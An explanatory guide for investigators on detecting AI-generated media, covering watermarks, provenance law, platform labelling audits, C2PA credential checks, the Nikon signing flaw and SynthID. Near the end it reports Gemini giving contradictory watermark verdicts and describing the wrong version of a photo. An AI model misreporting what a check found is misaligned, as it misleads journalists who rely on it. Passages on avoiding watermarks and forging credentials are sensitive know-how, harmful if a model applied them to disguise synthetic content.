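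OpenAI chose a narrower approach. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company will mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API customers decide whether to mark theirs. An operator who generates posts through the API can avoid the mark by not opting in. One who uses ChatGPT through a VPN server outside the EU may also receive unmarked text, depending on how OpenAI determines users' locations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU launch was due within weeks of the announcement. The figures in its title are OpenAI's own measure of how easily editing weakens the mark.

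These dates help explain why the 2026 takedown reports do not mention text watermarks. A test of the French network's September 2025 articles would find no watermark, because Anthropic announced its watermark almost a year later.

Access to text detectors is also limited. Anyone can upload a picture to the public checkers, but Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected groups, including journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and law enforcement. OpenAI is starting with researchers, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). A newsroom that expects to need a text detector during an election should apply well in advance.

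### Why open-weight models leave a gap

A text watermark comes from how a model picks each word. When several words would do equally well, a model normally chooses among them using a random number. Anthropic's system replaces that number with one it computes from a secret key and the few preceding words, so somebody with the key can later check whether the word choices match it. The company controls this step on a hosted service, but an operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can keep the ordinary random numbers and produce text with no watermark.

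InfoQ reports that Google has released its text-watermarking code for the software that many people use to run open models. An honest user can switch it on, but a covert operator has no reason to. Content credentials have the same weakness, because the program that writes the file also writes the metadata. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that current AI watermarks need the cooperation of whoever provides the model.

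Some operators already exploit this gap, or plan to. OpenAI learnt of a Chinese strategy of running open-weight models locally, called "cyber special operations", from a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan such an operation against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI mentioned the strategy again in June 2026. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, was generating its articles with self-hosted, uncensored models based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.

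In a case like CopyCop, testing the articles for a watermark would be useless, and an investigator would do better to examine the websites. The accompanying pictures and videos may still be worth testing, because an operator who runs a text model on their own computers may use a commercial service for video, which generally needs more computing power.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form, and anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose this visibly. DLA Piper (2026) dates the European Commission's guidelines on these duties to 20 July 2026. Under the guidelines, a deepfake can show something that does not exist but could, so the invented nurse Marta's picture of a crowded hospital corridor would probably count. The duty of visible disclosure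 covers only deepfakes and some published text, so EBU's guide is too broad in saying that all AI-generated content in the EU must now be labelled.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A picture made in October with an older tool might therefore lawfully contain no mark.

The provider's duty to mark output helps investigators more than the operator's duty to disclose, because it does not depend on the operator's honesty. The Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover Article 50, but this makes little difference when an operator runs the model privately and skips the marking step.

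A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed it by August. The code encourages providers to record the AI system, the provider, the time, and the kind of edit in the metadata, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). The time could help establish where a picture came from. If the corridor picture's credential showed that a tool had made it eight minutes before Marta posted it, the picture would be unlikely to be a stranger's old joke.

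California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool and mark images, video and audio with a hidden disclosure of the provider, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. The identifier could help a provider find the matching entry in its own records. The Act does not require a hidden disclosure in text. An October 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 1 January 2027. These platforms will have to make provenance information "conspicuously available" to users and, where technically feasible, must not knowingly strip it.

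China's *Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content* have applied since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that might confuse the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with a provider name or code and a content number. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users what they find. The files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with the Chinese tools Kling and HappyHorse contained a metadata field called "AIGC", which matches the Chinese format. The public checker for content credentials returned only an error for these files, so an investigator also needs a general metadata viewer to see the field.

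The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. The European Commission's election guidelines recommend that a label stay with content when people reshare it on the same platform. Neither text requires platforms to preserve the credential inside the file.

### What platforms label, keep and strip

Many platforms say they look for marks from AI tools. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found nine that rely on metadata marks or content credentials, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube. Tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how often this works.

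In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a credential naming OpenAI, and uploaded it to eight social platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, and viewers had to click on the description to see this. One video is too few to estimate how often platforms remove credentials. The test also could not show whether Sora's invisible watermark survived, because only OpenAI had the detector.

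Indicator ran a larger test that autumn, with 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools, and TikTok labelled only what users had made inside its app. Pinterest, the best at labelling images, labelled 55%.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Labelling varied with the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload, partly because platforms read different formats. Meta AI marks its images with a tag from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of these tags, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC noted in its comments on the audit that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials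 but missed Google's.

Rijsbosch and colleagues inspected their 17 files in September, then posted them from an empty account to four platforms and checked for labels a day later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's audit, March 2026 | Labelled by Rijsbosch and colleagues' count, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
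| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

The second test covered more tools, with only one or two files from each, so the columns are not a strict before-and-after comparison. Instagram's rise is still large enough to take seriously. Odd gaps remained on other platforms. For example, TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it did not label OpenAI's picture or video, though both had credentials.

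Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where the platforms allowed it and checked which signals remained in the files. Most were gone. Those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers can read had survived, which suggests that SynthID withstands ordinary posting. The evidence is thin, since only four of the 17 files originally contained SynthID and the team could not download every type of post from every platform. But it is consistent with OpenAI's reason for adding a watermark to images that already had credentials.

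TikTok wrote its own AI label into the files people download, both as metadata and as a content credential. A credential in a video saved from TikTok could therefore mislead an investigator, because it may record only TikTok's label and nothing about the tool that made the video. YouTube also attached C2PA signals to some downloads.

A platform's label is separate evidence from a mark in the file. Instagram and TikTok show whether the platform or the person posting applied the label, and Instagram, TikTok and YouTube sometimes name the signal behind it in the label's details. Platforms also label content that has no machine-readable mark. Luma's files contained only a logo, but Instagram labelled its picture and YouTube labelled its video, so those platforms must have used another method. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove labels based on it,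 but not labels based on more reliable signals. An investigator should save the label's wording and the explanation behind it, because both may change.

All these tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 real posts that they found by searching four platforms. Searches for words such as "war", "migrants" and "politician" turned up 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. Labelling was much more common among posts found with words such as "madewithai". People who advertise their use of AI may be more willing to label it, or less likely to strip the marks, but the researchers could not tell which. The count also leaves out any fakes that fooled the annotators, so the true share without a label could be higher.

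### Collecting a file without losing its marks

Platforms can alter uploaded files, so it matters which copy investigators examine. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends working with the original exported file and avoiding screenshots and re-exports. Investigators seldom have that file, so they should look for the copy that has passed through the fewest services and do as little as possible to it themselves.

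Suppose an investigator sees Marta's picture an hour after she posts it. The investigator first records the address of the post, the account's name and, if the platform shows one, its numerical identifier, and the time with its time zone. A screenshot of the whole page records the wording, the label and the number of shares, but it is a poor substitute for the picture itself because it is a new file without the original metadata. EBU found that SynthID's detector missed an AI image in a photograph of a screen.

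She then saves the picture in the largest version available, without cropping, editing or converting it. Cropping alone can hide a watermark. In a Reuters test that GDN Online republished, Meta's checker recognised all 40 original Muse Image pictures but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Saving a file the wrong way can also remove its credential. When The Decoder saved a Sora video with the site's download button, the file kept its credential, but a copy made by right-clicking and choosing "Save as" did not. If a page offers several ways to save a file, it is worth trying them all and keeping every copy.

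Next she computes a hash of each file, a short string of characters that a standard program derives from the file's contents. If a single byte changes, the hash changes. She stores the hash with the address and time, then runs her tests on a copy so that the saved file stays untouched. Anyone can later recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the one she collected. The hash cannot show what happened to the picture before she saved it.

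Other copies of the picture on Marta's account probably exist, and a reverse image search may find them on a forum, a website or another platform, perhaps from an earlier date. If the copies have different hashes, a service has usually compressed or resized the picture, and one copy may still have its credential. A campaign's own website is a good place to look, because simple sites often serve uploaded files unchanged. Some messaging services compress pictures sent as photos but don't alter those sent as documents. Earlier copies can also help show whether Marta's operators made the picture.

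Editors can have better copies of an image than platforms do. An editor who received a portrait or illustration by email from one of the invented journalists in Bogus Bylines may still have the attachment, while the version on the outlet's website had probably passed through its publishing software. An investigator who asks for the original email with its attachments, instead of a forwarded picture, might recover a credential and learn how the file arrived.

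If only a screenshot exists, it is still worth testing for a watermark, because some watermarks survive screenshots. Uploading a file to a public checker shares it with the company that runs the checker, so investigators should consider this before uploading private or sensitive material. They should at least save and hash the file before any upload.

### Recovering a lost credential

After a platform strips a credential from a file, a copy may still exist elsewhere. C2PA describes a combination of methods called Durable Content Credentials, in which the provider keeps a copy of the manifest outside the file and gives people a way to find it.

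A watermark can link a picture to its signed manifest even after a platform removes the metadata. When the tool makes the picture, it hides a short identifier in the pixels and stores the manifest under the same identifier. A detector can then read the identifier and look up the manifest. For Marta's corridor, this could recover the name of the tool, the time of creation and the list of edits, none of which are in the file from her post.

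The alternative is a fingerprint, a number calculated from what the picture looks like, which doesn't require hiding anything in the picture. Unlike hashes, fingerprints are similar for similar pictures, so software can recognize a slightly changed copy, much as a music-recognition app can identify a song from a noisy recording. The provider stores the fingerprint with the manifest. An investigator's software calculates a fingerprint for the copy from Marta's post and searches for a close match.

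Both methods need preparation by the provider, because even a perfect detector cannot recover a manifest that was never stored or that is stored where outsiders cannot search. Visible support is also still modest. By mid-May 2026, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's tests of whether products handle credentials correctly, and more than 120 other companies were interested. Passing does not by itself mean that a product supports recovery.

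A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than one still attached to its file. The signed record in an intact credential includes a hash of the content, so software can check that the record belongs to that exact file. That check fails once a platform has compressed the picture, and the link then depends on the watermark or the fingerprint. Fingerprint matching is probabilistic, and a doctored version of a real photograph may match the original's manifest. An attacker could copy the watermark identifier from someone else's picture into the corridor image, which could lead the investigator to a genuine manifest for the wrong file. She should therefore compare the picture with any thumbnail or edit history in the recovered record before relying on it.

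The SynthID watermark in an OpenAI image does less than this. OpenAI describes it as a signal that the image came from its tools, and doesn't mention using it to retrieve a lost credential. If Marta's picture had lost its credential but kept the watermark, the investigator would still know which company's records to ask about.

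## Checking a content credential and recognising a false one

An investigator who has a file with its credential intact can load it into a checking tool, called a validator. Public validators, such as the Content Credentials Verify website, show a short summary, usually a company's name and a line about any use of AI. The summary is based on several separate tests, and a file can pass all of them even if its record is false.

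### What a manifest contains

A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature. An assertion is a statement about the file, for instance that a tool created it or that somebody cropped it. C2PA (2025) defines 20 standard assertions and lets companies add their own, but requires only two in every manifest. One lists the actions the signer declares took place, such as "created" or "edited". If an AI system performed an action, the digital source type field should record this. The other required assertion is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to one exact file.

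The hard binding contains a hash, a short string that the signing tool computes from the bytes of the file, leaving out the manifest. The investigator stores the same kind of string with her evidence.

The claim lists the assertions, with a hash for each, and identifies the software that assembled them. That software signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only its holder should be able to use, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Because the signature covers the claim and the claim contains the hashes, rewriting an assertion or swapping in another picture causes a mismatch.

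A certificate connects the public key to its owner. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the type browsers use to confirm they have reached a bank's real website. A certification authority issues the certificate, and the validator accepts it if the chain of issuers leads to an authority on the validator's trust list.

A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service that confirms the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. Getting one requires an internet connection, so a camera in the field may sign without a timestamp, and the owner can add one later if the certificate has not expired. A manifest may also contain a signing time supplied by the signing tool, which is only as reliable as the tool's clock. Neither time proves when the picture was made, because a tool can sign an old file.

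Ingredients record what went into the file. When an editing program that supports credentials opens a signed picture, it writes a new manifest and keeps the old one as a "parent". Other ingredients may be components, such as a clip in a longer video, or inputs, such as the prompt given to an AI tool.

The validator tests only the newest manifest against the file. It cannot fully recheck the older ones because the file does not usually contain the earlier versions of the picture. C2PA explains in its guide for general readers that the editing program checks each ingredient when adding it and stores the result. Anyone reading an older manifest therefore relies partly on a check by someone else's software. Editors may also delete some assertions from earlier manifests, for example to protect a photographer at a protest. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, the new manifest must record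 the deletion.

### Running the check

The investigator can start with the hash. If the hash the validator computes differs from the one in the manifest, either something changed the file after signing or the manifest belongs to a different file. According to C2PA's technical specification, a validator cannot tell which. Routine compression by a platform and deliberate forgery both cause a mismatch, so it is a reason to look for a better copy, not evidence of deceit. A match establishes that the file is the one the signer signed, except for any parts the signer chose to exclude from the hash, such as ordinary metadata. The validator should report these as "additional exclusions", and anyone could have rewritten a caption or date stored in them.

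The next step is to check the signature. If the check fails, someone has altered the claim, the data is damaged, or the signature came from another key. Compression changes the picture but not the claim, so it does not explain a failed signature, which is therefore more suspicious than a mismatched file hash. If the check passes, somebody with access to the key signed this exact claim.

A verified signature is weak evidence until an analyst knows whose it is, because people can issue certificates to themselves. If the validator cannot connect the certificate to its trust list, it reports the signer as "untrusted". A forger's certificate would get this result, but so would one from a small developer who has not applied to a recognised authority. Validators may also use different lists, so a file can pass on one site and fail on another. The analyst should note which tool she used and when,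 and should not rely on the signer's name on an untrusted certificate, since anybody could have typed it.

The certificate must also have been valid at the time of signing. If there is a trusted timestamp, the validator checks the certificate's dates against it. Otherwise it uses the current date, so a genuine photograph without a timestamp fails validation once its certificate expires.

An authority can also revoke a certificate early, after a theft or the discovery of a flaw. The manifest may contain proof that the certificate was in good standing when the tool signed. If it doesn't, the validator can query the authority online, but the specification makes this optional because the query can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A validator that does not attempt the query must record the check as "skipped". The investigator should look for that word in the full technical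 results, because a simple summary may leave it out.

Under the specification, a signature remains valid after revocation if a trusted timestamp shows that it was made earlier. This rule protects honest work, but it also protects a false file signed before anyone noticed the problem that led to the revocation, unless the authority backdates it.

The assertions are worth reading closely only after the earlier checks. If the first action is "created" and the source type is AI, the signer is clearly stating that a machine made the picture. If the first action is "opened", the history starts with an existing file. If that file had no manifest, the validator reports its provenance as unknown, and the record contains no reliable information about how the picture was made, however respectable the signer. Newer manifests also separate the assertions that the signing tool created from those it gathered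 from elsewhere, which deserve less weight.

### Whom a credential identifies

The signer is whoever holds the certificate, usually the maker of a tool or device. The credential on a photograph from a signing camera identifies the camera's manufacturer, and the credential on an AI picture identifies the company that runs the image tool. If somebody then exports the AI picture from an editing program, the newest manifest identifies the maker of that program, and the image tool appears only in an earlier manifest.

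C2PA left personal identity out of its core standard, partly for privacy. An early version of the specification listed authorship among the subjects of assertions, but version 2.3 omits it from that list. People who want to sign as themselves can use an add-on, *Identity Assertion*, which lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and attach it to a file. That would do little to expose a false persona like Marta, because her operators control her accounts and a proof that "Marta" controls one could be accurate.

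Suppose the marketing firm's staff made the corridor picture with a commercial image tool, cropped it in an editing program and also posted it on a campaign website. The investigator downloads it from there with both manifests intact, and it passes every test.

| Question about the picture | What the manifests could contain | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI make it? | A "created" action with an AI source type | Whether some real corridor looks like this |
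| Which tool made it? | The tool's name, signed by its company | Which customer used it |
| When did it exist? | A trusted timestamp | Who first published it, and where |
| What happened to it later? | The editing program's manifest, with the crop and the original as parent | Changes made in software that writes no credentials |
| What did the user ask for? | The prompt, if the tool records prompts as inputs | The purpose of the request |
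| Who is behind Marta? | Nothing | The account's operator, the firm and the rival party |

The investigator now knows which company to contact and what time to give it. Identifiers in the manifests may also link the picture to others in the campaign.

### The camera that signed an AI picture

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a software update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, a function it described as a beta. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust in their work. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that, in a mode that merges several exposures into one, the camera would sign a photo partly built from an image taken on another Nikon without the signing function.

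Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, later got his camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The cryptography worked as designed. The hash matched, the signature verified and the certificate was genuine, but the camera had signed a picture it had not taken.

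Nikon suspended the service, then revoked every certificate it had issued and told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid proof of provenance. The decision was right, but it also affected genuine photographs, so a revoked Nikon credential from those weeks is not evidence that the picture is fake.

Revocation also worked less well than it should have. Suspending the service had only stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, so owners who did not connect their cameras to its cloud could keep signing. Horshack found that the available checking tools did not look for revocation by default, and his AI picture passed unless he forced the check. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the falsified pictures. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source program for reading credentials, to make the revocation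 check automatic. Version 2.3 of the specification, published that December, still lets validators skip the online query.

Nobody is known to have used the Nikon flaw in an influence operation, and none of the 2026 takedown reports describes a false credential. The case is still a warning that the strongest evidence in this field can be false. An operator who found such a flaw first and kept it secret could have given Marta's corridor the credential of a news photographer's camera.

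### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A credential can mislead even when no device is flawed. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, studied what they call an Integrity Clash, in which a picture's valid manifest describes human work while a watermark in its pixels marks it as AI-generated. Ordinary tools miss the conflict because each checks only the credential or only the watermark.

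The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, and added Pixel Seal, an invisible watermark from Meta. They gave one set a manifest that disclosed the use of AI, and another a misleading manifest that mentioned only an edit in a photo program and omitted the source type. For comparison, they kept a set with no marks and a set with only the watermark. For three more sets, they compressed the watermarked images, cropped them or simulated screenshots of them before attaching the misleading manifest. This gave seven sets of 500, or 3,500 images.

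They then submitted the same image to the Content Credentials Verify website twice, once with each manifest. The site described the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest and as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. Its only warning in both cases was about an unrecognised issuer, which appeared because the researchers had signed with their own certificate. A certificate from an approved commercial tool would have removed that warning.

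The watermark survived all the processing. The detector recovered at least 90% of its bits from every watermarked image, compared with about 50% from unmarked ones, as expected by chance. The researchers could therefore flag a contradiction whenever a valid manifest did not disclose AI but the pixels contained an AI watermark. This rule classified all 3,500 images correctly.

That perfect score came under favourable conditions, because the researchers had inserted the watermark themselves and had the right detector, which an investigator often lacks. All the images were AI-generated, so the absence of false alarms does not show how the rule would treat real photographs. If the real nurse used an AI tool to remove a passing patient from her photograph, the picture might acquire an AI watermark, and a later editing program might write a manifest that does not mention AI. The rule would then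 classify her picture as an "authenticated fake". A clash between the two signals is a good reason to examine a file further, but it does not establish which one is misleading or whether anyone intended to deceive.

The test on the Verify website is the more valuable result because one image was enough to show the gap. However, the misleading manifest printed in the paper contains only an "edited" action, while version 2.3 of the specification requires every ordinary manifest to include "created" or "opened". A strict validator should have flagged the omission. Enforcing this rule would catch badly formed manifests, but it would not stop a well-formed one from omitting the use of AI.

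Nemecek and colleagues propose that validators check the C2PA manifest and the watermark together and show users any conflict. They also want C2PA to consider requiring signing software to look for an existing watermark before it issues a manifest. Their experiments tested one watermark on still images only and did not include platforms' moderation systems. They point out that a weaker watermark might disappear during editing. The misleading manifest would then be the only signal left, so even a combined check would find no conflict.

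### Microsoft's count of what a checker can conclude

Microsoft helped to found C2PA and so has an interest in the standard's success, but its researchers are frank about the weaknesses. In their review, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worked out what a checker could conclude if a company used every available method on the same file. In their scenario, a company generates a file on its own secure servers and gives it a credential, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. It also keeps a copy of the manifest, as Durable Content Credentials require.

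Researchers identified 60 possible combinations of results, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence. In these, either the file has a valid credential with a matching hash, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. The 20 out of 60 is not a success rate, because some combinations are much more common than others. The researchers expect most files to have no usable signal until credentials become more widespread.

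Both situations require an unchanged copy, so a picture saved from a platform will not usually give a high-confidence result. Young and colleagues would not show these weaker results to the public by default, but suggest that companies make them available to forensic investigators. This division is sensible because a partial match could mislead someone scrolling through a feed but still give an investigator a useful lead.

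Where the signing happens also affects how much a credential proves. The owner of an ordinary computer usually fully controls its software, and could alter the program that writes the manifest or get another program to use the signing key. Phones offer better protection, because their operating systems can detect some tampering and isolate applications from one another. Cameras vary, and only some of the more expensive ones may have protected chips. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot provide high-confidence credentials unless it signs them in a secure part of its hardware. They also want the certificate to reflect how secure the signing environment was.

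The researchers also examine "reversal attacks", which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. In one scenario, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The resulting credential accurately records the use of AI, but a platform that reduces it to an "AI" label discredits the whole picture. Marta's operators could do this to the real nurse's photograph without forging anything. The proposed remedy is to show where the edit occurred, with a small image of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the change matters. Platforms would also have to preserve the full manifest for people who want to inspect it.

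In another scenario, someone uses a stolen certificate to give an AI-generated picture a camera's credential. The defence is to quickly report the theft, revoke the certificate and update trust lists. The Nikon case shows how much can go wrong between those steps. In a third scenario, someone changes the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata to make an old disaster look current. Validators can avoid spreading the false date by ignoring unsigned data or clearly separating it from signed records.

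The report concludes that advanced attackers, such as states, will be able to defeat credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. These methods remain useful against the many influence operations run by far less capable groups. But an investigator who suspects an intelligence service should not treat marks that pass every check as proof of where a picture came from.

### The reply from the standard's authors

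C2PA published its answer to critics in September 2025, the same month as the Nikon revocation and before the Microsoft and Integrity Clash papers. It rejects the idea that using certificates is a basic flaw, pointing out that websites and signed PDFs have long relied on the same technology. It also distinguishes the specification from the products that use it, since a tool that implements the rules badly will fail even if the rules are good.

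C2PA's main remedy is a conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum. Makers of signing tools and validators, and the authorities that issue certificates, sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they meet the requirements. C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. Authorities that follow its certificate policy can join the official C2PA trust list, which replaced an unofficial, internally maintained one. A separate list covers timestamping services.

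Signing products also receive a security level. The certification authority assesses the product's design and its condition at the time of certification, then records the level in the certificate. An investigator can use the level to distinguish a well-protected signing service from a weaker device. The public may never see it, since Young and colleagues found in January 2026 that there was still no guidance on how platforms should display security levels.

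The programme deals well with careless products and unknown signers, but less well with the Integrity Clash, because a conforming tool can still lack information about what happened to a picture before a user opened it. C2PA accepts that histories may have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that writes no credentials and then exports it from one that does, C2PA holds that the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, and that people who trust the signer can still trust the picture. Nemecek and colleagues treat much the same gap as a vulnerability.

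Who is right depends on what the signer could have known. When a news agency signs a photograph under its own name, an editor has presumably looked at it and the agency must answer for it, so it makes sense to trust the signer. But an editing program used by millions of people signs files automatically. If Marta's operators removed the image tool's manifest and exported the corridor picture from such a program, the file could carry a valid, trusted signature from a company whose staff had never seen the picture.

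## Testing images, audio and video for invisible watermarks

If Marta's operators strip the credential from the corridor picture, its pixels may still contain a watermark. Finding it requires a matching detector, and the company behind the watermark usually decides who may use one. The investigator will probably encounter Google's SynthID most often, because OpenAI and several other companies now add it to their output too.

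### How SynthID marks a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google built the system for pictures, which uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy that looks the same but contains a faint pattern. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score, which should be high if the encoder has marked the picture and low if not.

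Google trains the two together. In each round the encoder marks a picture, software damages the copy at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder scores what is left. The decoder also scores unmarked pictures that have had the same treatment. Training adjusts both networks to reduce missed marks and false alarms. In symbols, the encoder *f* and the decoder *g* minimise the average of

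ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

where *x* is a picture, τ is the random damage and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The right answer is +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. A further condition, d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, limits how different the marked picture may look from the original.

A looser limit lets the encoder make bigger changes, which survive more damage but are easier to see. The pattern can also contain a message, called the payload. A longer payload is harder to recover from a damaged picture. Google uses the payload to tell apart the models and partners that share the system.

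The encoder works on finished pictures, whichever model made them, so Google can use one system for all its image tools and offer it to other companies. For the same reason, it can mark a real photograph that someone has edited with one of those tools. A SynthID mark is therefore evidence that a picture passed through a tool, which may have changed only a small part of it.

### From a score to an answer

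Someone has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more unmarked images.

Gowal and colleagues set the threshold using pictures they know to be marked or unmarked. Suppose Google has scores for 9,999 unmarked pictures, and four of them are at least as high as the score of Marta's corridor picture. The estimated chance that an unmarked picture would score this high is (1 + 4) / (1 + 9,999) = 0.0005, or about one in 2,000. If Google accepts one false alarm per thousand unmarked pictures, Marta's picture counts as marked. The same calculation with marked pictures shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked one. If the score would be ordinary in both groups, the system can decline to answer.

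Google's tools sometimes give an unclear result. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists two common reasons. The picture may be too simple to hold a watermark, or the AI edit may have been too small.

### What Google measured

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 kinds of ordinary processing, such as rotation, colour filters, added text and compression. They set the threshold so that an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures would be wrongly flagged under the harshest processing.

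At that threshold, SynthID-O's decoder found 99.98% of the marked pictures when the strength of the changes varied at random, and 99.72% when every change was at its harshest. The best of the seven rival systems found 90.62% and 83.37%, respectively. SynthID-O did worst on combinations of changes, but it found 98.06% of marks after the harshest of them.

The payload was more fragile. SynthID-O's message is 136 bits long, and after the harshest combinations the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, an average of about 14 errors per message. Adding redundancy to the message would help, but investigators should expect cases where a detector finds a mark but cannot identify the model or partner it belongs to.

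The 99.98% is a strong result, but the researchers chose the 0.1% false alarm rate, so it does not show how often Google's public tools raise false alarms. Gowal and colleagues publish no results for the version that marks pictures from Google's own products, or for audio or video. They discuss deliberate removal and forgery of watermarks at length but give no success rates for either. The test photographs also leave out the logos, sketches and nearly uniform images that Google found hardest to mark, and campaign graphics often look like those.

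### Which detector reads which mark

Until autumn 2026, Google's watermark-checking website, the SynthID Detector, was open only to selected testers, mainly journalists and media professionals. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) dates the site's full release to 7 October. It is free, according to *Google opens SynthID detector* (The News International, 2026), and also covers some Google partners' tools. Google DeepMind's product page, *Google SynthID*, lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

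| Tool | Marks it reads | Files it accepts | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | SynthID from Google and partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio | Anyone |
| Gemini app | SynthID from Google's own tools, according to Google; content credentials | One image, video under 90 seconds, or audio under an hour | Signed-in users, about ten checks of each type a day |
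| OpenAI's website | SynthID and credentials from OpenAI | Images, audio; PDFs for credentials only | Anyone |
| OpenAI's API | The same | Same, with audio up to 60 seconds | Developers, free within limits |
| Meta's checker | Meta's own Content Seal | Images, video, audio | Anyone |

The list of partners on Google's page does not name ElevenLabs or Runway, though it may be incomplete. A negative result from the SynthID Detector is therefore weak evidence that a voice was not cloned, because the detector may not cover ElevenLabs, a popular voice tool. OpenAI's checker does not accept video because the company has discontinued Sora. OpenAI recommends audio clips of 10 to 60 seconds, so an investigator with a longer recording should trim a copy and note which part she tested.

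Google's *Detect AI-generated images* describes a separate product with a similar purpose, the AI Content Detection API, which uses noise and other flaws rather than a watermark to estimate whether a machine made a picture. Google warns that the API can flag authentic images and must not be the sole basis for removing content. Anyone who reports that "Google's detector" flagged a picture should specify which product they used.

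OpenAI's and Google's instructions also differ on what a negative result means. OpenAI's API guide, *Content provenance*, treats "not detected" as an absence of evidence, because compression or cropping may have weakened the mark. Google tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file, but it acknowledges later on the same page that many alterations can destroy the mark. OpenAI's interpretation is correct for both companies' tools.

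### Why a chatbot's answer is different

OpenAI's API returns only "detected" or "not detected" for each type of mark, with no score, so an investigator cannot tell a clear detection from a marginal one. Checking a file through Gemini involves more steps. The chatbot has to recognise that the question calls for a watermark check, send the file to the detector, receive the result and write a reply. Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, wrote that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" in its response. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong answer even if the detector works perfectly.

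The Intercept, an American news site, ran into this problem on 22 January 2026. The White House had posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong composed. According to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide*, its reporters gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. The Intercept published a story after Gemini replied that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original.

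Google then said it could not reproduce the result, so the reporters asked again. Gemini's second answer did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It called the White House picture authentic and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fits only the other version of the picture. In a third test, Gemini used SynthID and this time replied that the picture was not made with Google's AI.

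Google never explained the discrepancy. The first answer may have been a false positive, or the third a false negative. Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of The Intercept's first question, but The Intercept had not kept it.

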